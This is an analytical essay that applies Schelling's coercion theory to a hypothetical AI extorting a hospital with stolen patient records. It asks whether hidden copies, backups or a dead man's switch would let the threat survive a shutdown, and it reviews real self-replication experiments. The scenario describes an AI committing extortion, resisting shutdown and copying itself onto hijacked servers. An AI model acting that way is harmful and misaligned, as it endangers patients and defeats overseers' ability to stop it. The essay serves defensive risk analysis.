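# Copies of an AI and the credibility of its threats and promises

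## Threats, promises and what it means to copy an AI

Coercion is the use of threatened harm to change what someone does. Robbers, blockading navies and ransomware gangs all use it. The theory of coercion developed around people and states, each of which exists only once, but an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be copied. At its core is a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file and has suitable hardware can run it in ten places at once or keep a secret spare on a disk. The victim of a threat from such a system might therefore face an opponent that outlasts the machine it was running on. If the victim made a deal, it would also be unclear exactly who the other party was.

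### The threat and the promise inside it

Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear strategy during the Cold War. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), separates coercion from brute force. An army that seizes a town can ignore what the townspeople want, but a blackmailer needs his victim to do something for him, so the harm has to depend on what the victim does. Schelling remarks that certain death gives a man no choice. Coercion also requires room for a bargain, which means the threatener must care more about getting his way than about doing the damage, and the victim must prefer giving in to suffering the damage.

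Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, analyzes a guard's warning, "One more step and I shoot." The warning works only because it also implies that the guard won't shoot if the intruder stops. The warning is a coercive threat, a declaration that harm will follow unless the target does, or refrains from, a named act. The guard's implied promise is the assurance, which is a stated or unstated promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies.

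Threats and promises are both hard to make believable. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) is most interested in threats that the threatener would rather not carry out. Once the victim has refused, such a threat has already failed, and carrying it out only leaves the threatener worse off. He therefore has to commit himself beforehand, for instance by staking his reputation or by hiring an agent who is paid to carry out the threat. People need promises wherever one side makes the last move and could gain by cheating. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but can't be sure the man will stay silent. The prisoner would gladly swear to it, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding. The best solution Schelling offers is for the prisoner to reveal a guilty secret of his own that the kidnapper could use against him.

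Schelling also distinguished threats that deter from threats that compel, for which he coined the term "compellence". To deter, the threatener tells the target not to start something, sets up a response that starting it would trigger, and waits, ideally forever. To compel, the threatener demands that the target act and sets a deadline that leaves enough time to comply but not so much that the target can ignore the demand.

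### A hospital and a deadline

Suppose an AI has obtained a hospital network's patient records and the credentials (passwords and access keys) for its computer systems. It writes to the managers and demands that they give it an account with a cloud computing company, at the hospital's expense, by Friday. It threatens to publish the records and use the credentials to disrupt the hospital's systems if they don't, and promises to leave the hospital alone if they do.

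The AI is trying to compel the hospital to act, so its threat has the weaknesses that Schelling found in such threats. "Do nothing" is a clear instruction, but "open an account" doesn't specify how large an account or for how long. It is also harder to show in advance that the AI will keep its word once the hospital complies. A sentry who holds his fire while an intruder stays back shows his good faith every minute. If he instead orders the intruder to retreat a mile and promises not to demand a second, his only evidence is a long record of keeping his word. Schelling notes that ordinary blackmailers have the same problem. If the AI had only warned the hospital not to call the police, it would have been deterring, and each quiet day would have made its assurance a little easier to believe.

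The managers could also open the account on Friday and close it on Monday. Schelling argues that when compliance stretches over time, the threatener needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can repeat. The AI therefore has a reason to keep the records after the hospital has complied, and as long as it keeps them, its promise to leave the hospital alone is hard to believe.

The managers will give in only if they believe that the AI can do the harm, that it will do so if they refuse, and that it will not if they comply.

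The AI can prove that it has the means to carry out its threat by attaching a page of genuine records to its message. But the means alone do little to make the threat credible, as Schelling illustrates with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A maker of explosives walks past the London police with a bomb in his coat, and they leave him alone. He explains that he is protected more by their belief that he would set it off than by the bomb itself. Political scientists use the word "resolve" for this willingness to carry out a threat even when doing so leaves the threatener worse off. For an AI, resolve means how likely the system is to do the harm when the time comes, even if that leaves it worse off, and need not imply any inner life.

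*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes a target that weighs the other side's resolve, or how likely it is to follow through if the target resists, against its restraint, or how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. Restraint in this sense covers slightly more than the guard's rider. A hospital that pays on Friday and receives a new demand over the same records in November has bought very little, even if the records stay private throughout.

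Scholars and practitioners have tended to focus on making threats frightening and to take the assurance for granted. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book about pressure on states with nuclear weapons programmes, argues that targets often defy credible threats because they expect to suffer either way. One of its examples is WannaCry, a program released in May 2017 by hackers linked to North Korea, which encrypted the files on some 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Victims had little reason to think that payment would bring their files back, and a week later only about 300 had paid. Missing assurance is surely not the whole explanation, since some victims must have had backups and others must have had files that were not worth $300. But roughly one payment for every 800 computers is very few when the harm had already been done. The chapter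 adds that victims who cannot wait for their data, such as hospitals, are more likely to pay, which makes a hospital a natural target for the AI in the example.

A little arithmetic ties the beliefs together. Let *p* be the probability of harm if the hospital defies the threat, *q* the probability of harm if it complies, *H* the damage in money and *c* the cost of the account. Refusing costs the hospital *pH* on average, and complying costs *c* + *qH*. On these terms alone, paying makes sense only if

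*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

The difference *p* − *q* is the AI's leverage. Suppose the damage would be $10 million and the hospital puts *p* at 90 per cent. If it trusts the promise and puts *q* at 10 per cent, it should be willing to pay up to $8 million for an account. If it thinks the records will probably leak anyway and puts *q* at 70 per cent, the most it should pay falls to $2 million, even though the threat is just as credible. A real hospital would also consider the law and the precedent it was setting. These would change how much it was willing to pay, but a threat for which *p* and *q* are equal would still give the AI no leverage.

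### What there is to copy

"Copying an AI" sounds like a single act, but a working AI agent has several parts, and someone can copy one without the others.

The weights are the file of learned numbers that defines a model. A model with 500 billion of these numbers, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Ordinary software, much of it free to download, feeds text to the model, carries out the commands that come back (open this folder, send this message) and reports the results. The instructions are text that gives the model its role and its goal. The memory is the text of the work so far, which engineers call the context, and any notes the agent has saved for later.

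In the hospital case, the demand and the promise are stored in the AI's memory. A new system started from the same weights would have no trace of the hospital in it. The power to do harm comes separately, from the stolen records and credentials, which are plain data that a human accomplice could hold just as well on a memory stick. A copy that has the weights but not the records is no more dangerous to these patients than any other program of its kind.

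Three terms distinguish these cases. An instance is one running process of a model, with its own context, memory and task, so two people using the same chatbot at the same time are using two instances. A copy is any additional set of the same weights, running or stored, with or without the same memory. A backup is a copy that is not running. The numbers of instances and copies can differ widely, because an AI company can serve thousands of conversations from a handful of copies.

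The hospital first needs to know what it would have to switch off. This is a more practical question than whether a perfect duplicate of a person would be that person, which philosophers have long debated.

### Four arrangements behind the same message

The message itself gives the managers little help, since the same words could come from any of four quite different set-ups.

Suppose first that many full copies are running at once, each on its own rented server and each with the instructions, the memory of the demand and the stolen records. (Researchers have begun to test whether current AI systems could set this up unaided.) The managers trace the message to one server and persuade the hosting company to shut it down. That ends one instance, but the others keep running. To remove the threat, the managers would have to stop every instance that can do the harm or find a measure that works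 against all of them at once. New passwords would make the stolen credentials useless to every instance, but they would not recover any of the patient records.

If the copy is a stored backup, only one instance is running, and all activity stops when the hosting company shuts it down. The backup file remains, but it needs a trigger, such as a timer, an accomplice, or a small program that starts it when the running instance stops responding. To prevent this, the managers would have to find and delete the file or disable the trigger, and they may not know that either exists. If the instance saved the backup before the theft, however, the revived system would have neither the records nor any trace of having made a demand.

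A single instance of a model can run across several machines. The largest models do not fit into the memory of one machine, so operators divide the weights among several, and each machine does part of the calculation for every word. Five servers may then hold one instance rather than five copies. The hospital would need to stop only one of them to halt the instance, unless another machine holds the same portion of the weights and the software can send the work there. The number of servers is therefore a poor guide to the number of copies, since additional servers may run copies that could survive a shutdown or may only add points at which the one instance can fail.

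In the last arrangement, an agent duplicates itself without copying any weights, which in the terms above produces a new instance but no new copy. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, lets people run agents whose distinctive part is a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that set out the agent's personality and instructions. The agent sends requests over the internet to an AI company's model for everything that requires a language model. To duplicate itself, it has to rent a server, install the free software, transfer the files and start the program. A terabyte of weights is about twenty million times larger than those files, so this is by far the easiest kind of duplication to carry out and to hide.

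It also leaves the agent dependent on someone else. If every duplicate sends its requests to one company, that company can disable them all by blocking those requests, wherever the duplicates' files are stored. The hospital would have to convince the company to do this, and the company would have to pick out the agent's requests from its ordinary traffic. The block might not last, because the agent's software can switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download and run). The managers would then have to go back to searching for servers.

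On Thursday evening, the managers have a message and a page of real patient records, but they can't tell which of these set-ups they are dealing with. They need to know whether tracing and stopping the instance that sent the message would help, and whether they could rely on its promise if they paid instead.

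## When stopping one instance leaves a threat standing

Suppose the managers trace the message to a rented server, and the hosting company switches it off. If the AI's only instance was running there and nothing is set to start a backup, the threat is over. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, thinks this remedy will soon stop working. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes his warning of a time when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. According to the same article, some experts doubt that the models his group tested could replicate in the real world.

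Thousands of copies would not be enough to keep a threat alive, however. For the hospital to remain in danger after it has stopped one instance, four premises have to hold:

1. A surviving copy has the means to do the harm.
2. That copy knows of the threat and can find out whether the hospital met the demand.
3. It is willing to carry out the threat.
4. The hospital cannot disable every such copy in time.

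If any of these is false, extra copies add nothing.

### What a surviving copy needs

Suppose the AI runs on ten servers but keeps the stolen records and credentials on only one of them. Once the hosting company wipes that server, the other nine copies have nothing to publish, and having more copies would not change that.

New passwords would deal with the credentials but not with the records. If the AI has already posted the records on a criminal forum, they will circulate, and may cause the hospital trouble for years, whether or not any copy of the AI survives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that stopping the source of a harmful output may not undo the damage once other people or systems have acted on it. Leaking the records also ends the AI's threat, because the hospital has no reason to pay for secrecy once they are public. An accomplice who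 holds the records privately is more worrying, since he could still demand money after the last copy of the AI is gone. The managers therefore have to count copies of the records separately from copies of the AI.

A surviving copy also needs to remember the demand and have some way of learning how the hospital responded. A backup made before the threat would not contain the demand. A copy that does remember it may have lost access to the mailbox where the managers send their replies, so it cannot tell whether the hospital has paid. It might publish on Friday or hold back, but either way its behaviour no longer depends on what the hospital does, so it adds nothing to the AI's leverage. To stay informed, the copies need a shared mailbox or some other channel, which investigators can watch or block.

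The threat also depends on whether a surviving copy would carry it out. By the time that copy has to act, the hospital has refused and the police may be involved. Publishing the records won't get it a cloud account and may help investigators find the server. Only experiments can show how often AI systems would go ahead anyway. A thousand copies are no more dangerous than one if all of them would hold back, but if some would publish and others would not, having more copies makes it more likely that a willing one survives.

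To carry out the threat, a surviving copy also needs the means, the knowledge and the willingness. One copy may have the records but no memory of the demand, while another remembers the demand but has no records. Unless they can exchange files, neither can carry out the threat.

The last premise concerns the hospital's own abilities. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a discussion with British Foreign Office officials, explains that redundancy makes a system hard to switch off because someone has to find and disable every point that keeps it going. Software engineers build in redundancy on purpose because they consider a single point of failure a serious design flaw. An AI that runs on ten servers at ten hosting companies has the same protection. But if all ten servers belong to one customer account at one company, the company can stop them all by closing the account.

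The search also has to finish in time. The hospital's deadline is Friday, so finding the last copy on Monday is too late if that copy published the records on Saturday. The shutdown must also last. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat permanently. He points out that a dormant copy could survive containment and start up again when the authorities lift their emergency measures. If the managers reconnect their network on Monday without having dealt with such a copy, they face the same threat they faced on Thursday.

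### The odds of finding every copy

Let *d* be the probability that the hospital and its helpers disable any given copy in time, and let *n* be the number of copies that could carry out the threat. If success against one copy has no bearing on success against another, the probability of disabling all of them is *d* multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one survives is therefore

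1 − *d*ⁿ.

If *d* is 90 per cent, a single copy has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the search. The chance that at least one copy survives is 65 per cent for ten copies and 99.5 per cent for fifty. This is the strongest argument for Ladish's view.

The quality of the search matters as much as the number of copies. If the hospital's helpers miss only one copy in a hundred, the chance that at least one of ten copies survives is about 10 per cent, the same as for a single copy against the weaker search. With fifty copies, the chance would be 39 per cent.

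In practice, stopping one copy often affects the chance of stopping the others, and it can make them harder to catch. When one server goes offline, the copies on other servers may notice and move, or publish immediately. The hospital would do better to find several copies quietly and have the hosting companies stop them at the same moment.

It can also happen that one measure catches everything. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and here it means one event or measure that disables all copies at once. Let *c* be the probability that the hospital finds such a measure and applies it in time. Otherwise its helpers must hunt the copies one by one, as before. The probability that at least one survives then becomes

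(1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*ⁿ).

The chance that at least one copy survives can never exceed 1 − *c*, however large *n* is. If *c* is 50 per cent, the chance is just under 50 per cent with fifty copies and practically the same with five thousand. If *c* is 90 per cent, the chance cannot exceed 10 per cent with any number of copies, and a single copy had that same 10 per cent chance without a common cause.

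These probabilities change what the hospital should be willing to pay. In the earlier example, the damage was $10 million, and the managers put the chance of harm at 90 per cent if they refused and 10 per cent if they paid. Now suppose that they would try to disable the AI before refusing, at no cost, and that the 90 per cent applies only if at least one copy survives. If there is only one copy, the chance of harm if they refuse falls to 9 per cent, slightly lower than if they pay, so the AI has no leverage.

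| Copies | Chance that at least one survives | Most the hospital should pay | Chance of survival if *c* is 50% | Most it should pay if *c* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | nothing | 5% | nothing |
| 10 | 65% | $4.9 million | 33% | $1.9 million |
| 50 | 99.5% | $8.0 million | 49.7% | $3.5 million |

The inputs are invented, and a real hospital would have only a rough idea of any of them. But the table shows why an AI that wanted something from the hospital would bother to copy itself, and how much of the benefit it would lose if all its copies shared a weakness.

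### What copies have in common

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this problem, but unlike the hospital, they want the spare equipment to survive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a simple model in a handbook for its risk analysts. The model divides a pump's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable every pump in the group. The share of failures of the second kind is called *β*. Adding pumps makes it less likely that all of them will fail separately, but it doesn't prevent failures from shared causes.

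The NRC handbook lists factors that can make components fail together, including a shared design or manufacturer, maintenance, environment and operating conditions. Using different types of component only partly protects against this. Some reactors have both electric and steam-driven emergency water pumps, so that a loss of electricity does not stop them all. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, pumps of both types failed because of their packing, the material that seals the pump.

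Copies of an AI have the same weights by definition, so they are even more alike than two pumps from one factory. In the hospital case, they could have several other things in common:

- **A provider.** If every copy runs on one cloud company's machines, that company can stop them all. The same goes for duplicated agents that send their requests to one AI company's model.
- **A credential.** The copies may all use one access key to reach their servers, their shared files or the hospital's network. Whoever can revoke the key can lock out every copy that depends on it.
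- **A vulnerability.** If the AI got into other people's computers through one software flaw, an update that closes the flaw may stop it from returning. A weakness in the agent's own software might let investigators disable each copy in the same way.
- **A payment route.** Rented servers cost money. If one account pays for all of them, a bank or payment company can freeze it, although the servers may keep running until the next bill falls due, which could be well after Friday.

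A measure makes little difference unless it reaches all or nearly all of the copies. Suppose thirty of the fifty copies depend on one AI company, which blocks them, and the other twenty run on open weights elsewhere. If the search still catches each of those twenty with 90 per cent probability, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one survives. The NRC's analysts use a more detailed model for this reason, with separate probabilities for two components failing together, three failing together and so on. The simple model assumes that a shared cause affects either every copy or none, so the hospital should use it only for measures that would reach every copy.

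These common weaknesses are the main reason why "impossible to neutralise" is an overstatement. A measure that works on all copies at once is as effective against a thousand as against ten, although tracking them down one at a time becomes hopeless as their number grows. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise reject the idea that a system spread over many machines is inherently uncontrollable. Stopping one instance ends the wider activity if the other parts depend on it or if someone can interrupt them too.

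How easily anyone can stop all the copies depends on where they are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems confined to datacentres. It leaves open whether a system that has spread across personal computers can feasibly be shut down, and the methods it mentions for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid. Gruetzemacher lists what an AI system needs to operate, including datacentres, networks and power, and calls these its survival dependencies. In principle, a government could disable many copies by shutting these down. But no government would black out a region to protect one hospital's records, and the blackout would probably do patients more harm than the leak.

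So *c* depends on who is defending and how much damage they will accept. The hospital acting alone can change its own passwords, and with help from the police and a cloud company it can also have accounts closed and keys revoked. *c* also depends on timing. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI system escapes control when it still relies on identifiable computers and has not yet built up redundancy. If the managers call for help on Thursday evening, the copies may still share a provider or an account, but by the following week they may not.

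### A switch in place of a second copy

An AI without a second copy can still make its shutdown dangerous by setting up a dead man's switch, a mechanism that carries out the harm unless someone keeps cancelling it. Trains have long had a benign version, in which the driver holds down a pedal or handle and the train stops if he collapses. In the hospital case, the AI could leave the records with a small program set to publish them at midnight, and postpone publication by a day each evening. If the hosting company shuts the AI down on Thursday afternoon, the program publishes the records at midnight that night.

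The program needs no model weights and would run on the cheapest rented server. It has the means to do harm and only has to check whether the evening message arrived. It follows a rule that the AI set in advance, so carrying out the threat takes no resolve. This is the kind of commitment Schelling recommended. The hospital can still defeat the switch by finding it. If investigators can take over the AI's server without stopping it, they may also be able to keep sending the evening message while they search.

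A dead man's switch has a drawback for the threatener because it can fire by mistake. The AI's server might crash, or the hosting company might suspend the account over an unpaid bill. If the evening message has a 1 per cent chance of failing to arrive each day, the chance of at least one failure in thirty days is about 26 per cent. A failure exposes the patients even if the hospital has paid and the AI would have kept its promise. So unless the AI dismantles the switch as soon as the hospital complies, the switch makes harm more likely after payment as well as after refusal, and the hospital should pay less.

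The AI could set the program to publish only after a week of silence. That would prevent most accidents, but it would also give the hospital a week to find the program after shutting down the AI, and no other delay would avoid both problems.

Gruetzemacher considers the same difficulty for defenders. He proposes automatic circuit breakers for some AI emergencies, and he wants a broken circuit breaker to disconnect the systems it protects by default. But he considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, because a false alarm would do so much damage. The AI's switch has the opposite default, because any interruption to the AI's messages leads to publication.

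### Submarines, Perimeter and the possibility of a bluff

Nuclear states face the AI's problem on a much larger scale. They want their threat of retaliation to survive an attack on the people who would order it. Strategists say that a force able to retaliate after such an attack has a second-strike capability. Missile submarines are the best-known example, because an enemy that destroyed the capital and every airfield would still have to find the submarines hidden in the ocean.

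A submarine also has to satisfy the other three premises. It has the means because it carries the missiles, but its crew must find out that their country has been attacked and be willing to respond. Britain prepares for this with letters of last resort, in which the prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Without such orders, a surviving submarine might be as ineffective as a copy of the AI that has the records but doesn't know what the hospital did.

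The Soviet Union built something closer to a dead man's switch. Its Perimeter system, in service since January 1985, can transmit launch orders to missile forces if its sensors detect the shock, light, radioactivity and pressure of a nuclear strike, even if the high command no longer exists. On 26 September 1983, sixteen months before Perimeter entered service, another Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches and reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came. The program with the patient records has no one to question a false alarm before it acts.

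The comparison with submarines fails because the hospital has no count of the AI's copies and may not know whether any exist. Submarines are enormous and take years to build, and rivals can count them in shipyards and harbours. A government that fears a British attack knows roughly how many missile submarines Britain has, even though it does not know where they are. The threat is strong because an enemy can be sure that the submarines exist but cannot be sure of finding them.

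This allows the AI to bluff. It can claim without effort that forty copies are standing by when there are none. Since an AI without copies has just as much reason to make this claim as an AI with forty, the managers learn very little from the claim alone. They have to rely on what they know about how easily such a system could have copied itself.

The hospital's managers can have reason to pay even if they mostly disbelieve the claim that hidden copies exist. Suppose they are sure they can stop the instance they have traced, but think there is a one in four chance that hidden copies exist. If a hidden copy would publish with 90 per cent probability, refusing carries a 22.5 per cent chance of harm, while paying still carries a 10 per cent chance. Paying therefore lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points, so with $10 million at stake, the managers could justify paying up to $1.25 million.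 If they pay, they may never learn whether the copies existed.

The managers could ask for proof that the threat still stands. A message that arrives after the shutdown is weak evidence, because the AI could have scheduled it in advance. A correct answer to a question they thought of that morning is better evidence, because it shows that someone is still reading their messages, though that might be a human accomplice. If the answer comes with a page of records they have not seen before, they also know that the sender has the means of harm. They still don't know how many senders there are. Each reply also gives investigators another chance to trace its source, so the AI has to weigh being believed against staying hidden. A navy can largely avoid this tradeoff by letting its rivals count its submarines in harbour.

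Silence is harder to interpret. Gruetzemacher expects that a rogue AI contained by a network shutdown would probably stay hidden, and that the authorities would then be tempted to restore the network too early. The hospital would face a smaller version of that temptation after a quiet weekend. If Friday's deadline passes and no records appear, the managers have some reason to think that no copy willing to carry out the threat survived, and more reason with each further week. But a copy waiting for a better moment would be just as quiet. How worried they should remain depends largely on how hard it is for an AI system to make a working copy of itself and keep it hidden.

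## Whether AI systems can make and hide working copies

Since 2024, several research groups have told AI models to copy themselves and recorded how often this produced a working copy. These experiments are better evidence about making copies than about hiding them, because the researchers mostly measured whether a copy worked, not whether anyone could find it.

### Copies on hijacked servers

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves under controlled conditions. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine of ten, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*.

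Tests with a British suite called RepliBench supported a more cautious conclusion in 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's control, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time. The models passed many of the separate tasks, but the researchers judged that they posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models did well at tasks such as using a cloud provider's website but struggled to install copies and keep their access to the machines. An AI that threatens people most needs to keep that access, because a copy can't carry out a threat once a server's owner has deleted it.

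In May 2026 Palisade Research, Jeffrey Ladish's group, tested the steps together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an AI agent in a single instruction to break into a second server and install a complete working model there, along with the software that turns a model into an agent. Palisade counted a run as a success once the new copy answered requests. Earlier tests had made it easier to get into the target. In a second Fudan experiment, for example, the model succeeded 70 per cent of the time, but it had direct access to the target from the start.

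| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Successes when it didn't refuse | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
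| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

The second column matters because Claude and GPT are closed models. Their weights stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so an agent that uses them has no weights of its own to copy. In these runs it installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up some model on a hijacked server, not whether Opus 4.6 can escape. If the AI threatening the hospital ran on a closed model, anything it left behind in this way would be a different model working from its instructions. That successor might still carry out the threat, but the hospital would have even less reason to expect it to behave like the system that sent the message.

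Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of the runs where it didn't refuse. It is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters (learned numbers).

The last two columns differ because many of the models declined the task in some runs. An AI that has already robbed a hospital presumably wouldn't refuse to copy itself, so the rates that exclude refusals are more relevant to the managers. Air and colleagues also point out that anyone who has a model's open weights can train it not to refuse.

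Installing the copy was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gained full control of the target in every run it didn't refuse, but only 16 per cent of those runs ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6, released three months later, was about as good at breaking in but produced a working copy five times as often.

An AI with a 33 per cent chance of copying itself successfully can improve its odds by trying repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, six of them would give it a 91 per cent chance of at least one working copy, although each failure might leave traces for somebody to find.

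Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and gave it one prompt. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The last copy was running normally when the researchers ended the experiment.

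The agents worked under easy conditions. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the monitoring a company would normally have. Each also stored its login details where an intruder could find them, which Air and colleagues say real websites rarely do. The agents didn't have to look for targets, because the researchers had set up the next server under a known name. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, badly protected and powerful enough to run a model. The chain shows that one AI can become four within an afternoon when suitable servers are available, but it gives little evidence of how many such servers an AI would find.

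### Copies on television boxes

If copies could run on cheap household devices, there would be far more places to search. On 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published two experiments on this. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes both in detail.

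In the first, the researchers ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters on fifteen off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a small part of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that speed, they would take more than ten minutes to write a 200-word demand to a hospital.

In the second experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a model could spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested managed this on its own. But the researchers had left the devices without any login check, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes them as calling the result an upper bound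 on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one.

The model that could spread was too large for the devices, and even the smaller models that nearly fit didn't spread reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close. They project from past improvement that a model with about 30 billion parameters could have the necessary ability by the end of 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical in November. Palisade's result from May gives the forecast some support, because a 27-billion-parameter model had already completed every step, but it ran on a datacentre chip, which the television boxes lack.

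Cheap boxes also make it harder for an AI to maintain a threat. The fifteen boxes together hold one instance, so losing any one of them can stop it. If each box has a 1 per cent chance of being unplugged on a given day, the chance of losing at least one that day is 14 per cent.

They are also slow to set up. Anthropic estimates that the 26-billion-parameter model, running at the speed of the boxes, would need 71 to 150 hours to get one new instance working. If every instance made another in each round, going from one instance to at least ten would take four rounds, or about 12 to 25 days even if nothing went wrong. An AI that wrote to the hospital on Monday couldn't build that many by Friday. It could have built them beforehand, but then somebody would have to tell them about the demand. Once they were in place and informed, their slow running speed would matter much less, because publishing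 a stolen file takes only a few commands.

Outside experts disagreed about how alarming the work was. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called it an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the same outlet that AI models could spread by themselves but that this was not guaranteed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, found the research unsurprising and cautioned that nobody had independently verified it. Martin's criticism seems fair for the television boxes, but it applies less to the Palisade results, which used ordinary datacentre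 hardware and did not depend on a forecast.

### Where a copy could hide

The hardware needed to run a working copy varies widely between models. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an Nvidia datacentre chip that Air and colleagues say costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Qwen3.5-122B needs two of the newer H100 chips, at $5 to $8 an hour. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so at that size it would need at least thirteen 80-gigabyte chips like the A100s in Palisade's tests. Relatively few machines on the internet could hold it, and somebody is probably monitoring most of them. A closed frontier model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems.

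An AI therefore has to choose between capable copies and copies that are easy to place. This protects the hospital less than it seems to, because a small model could publish the records even if stealing them took a very capable one.

Transferring the files can also reveal a copy. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B come to about 119 gigabytes, which would take 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic sees a trade-off that favours defenders, because spreading quickly means sending large, noticeable files to newly infected devices, so an AI has to spread slowly to avoid notice.

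This signal is strong in a household but weak in a datacentre, where companies that develop AI move files of this size all the time and thousands of servers run language models. Air and colleagues list other difficulties for defenders. The copies in their tests didn't all have the same configuration, and each took only 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure covers intrusions of every kind, and an AI copy that keeps an expensive chip busy might be noticed sooner. The server's owners are best placed to notice it, but they have probably never heard of the hospital and may wipe the machine without telling anyone what was on it.

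In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for open-weight models, instead of transferring them. Many people download such weights, so the hospital can't hope to remove every copy, but it only has to find the copies that come with the records and the memory of the demand. The files holding the records and memory could be very small compared with the model that would use them, and therefore easier to hide.

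Agents like OpenClaw copy only a few small text files, so they avoid the problem of size. The essay *personality self replicators* argues that this makes them deserve more attention, since stealing weights is hard for current models. The Palisade and Anthropic experiments tested copying weights, so they don't show how often copying only the text files would work.

A backup is the easiest kind of copy to hide. A 119-gigabyte file fits on a memory stick, needs no special chip and sends nothing over the network while idle. But to become dangerous it needs suitable hardware and something to start it, and there is little evidence that AI systems can arrange both. In most of Palisade's follow-up runs, the researchers' own software loaded a saved copy and launched it against the next target. When the agents had to start their successors themselves, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working replica in 2 of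 32 runs and another Qwen model did so in 1 of 16. The chain from Canada to India also relied on agents starting their successors, but each original was still running when it launched its copy, so the chain did not test whether a backup can start after the original is gone.

### How well defenders have removed botnets

Defenders have years of practice with software that spreads across other people's machines. Some of it builds botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely, often to flood websites with traffic. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), Engadget's Igor Bonifacic compares self-replicating AI to botnets and finds the threat less novel than it seems.

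Anthropic based its hypothetical fleet of AI hosts on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand Android television boxes. (Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts the figure at more than 1.8 million.) Anthropic estimates that such a fleet could hold about 133,000 instances of the 26-billion-parameter model, which together would have only roughly the computing power of forty H100s. But a threat against one hospital doesn't require much computing power, and it would be hard to find all 133,000 instances.

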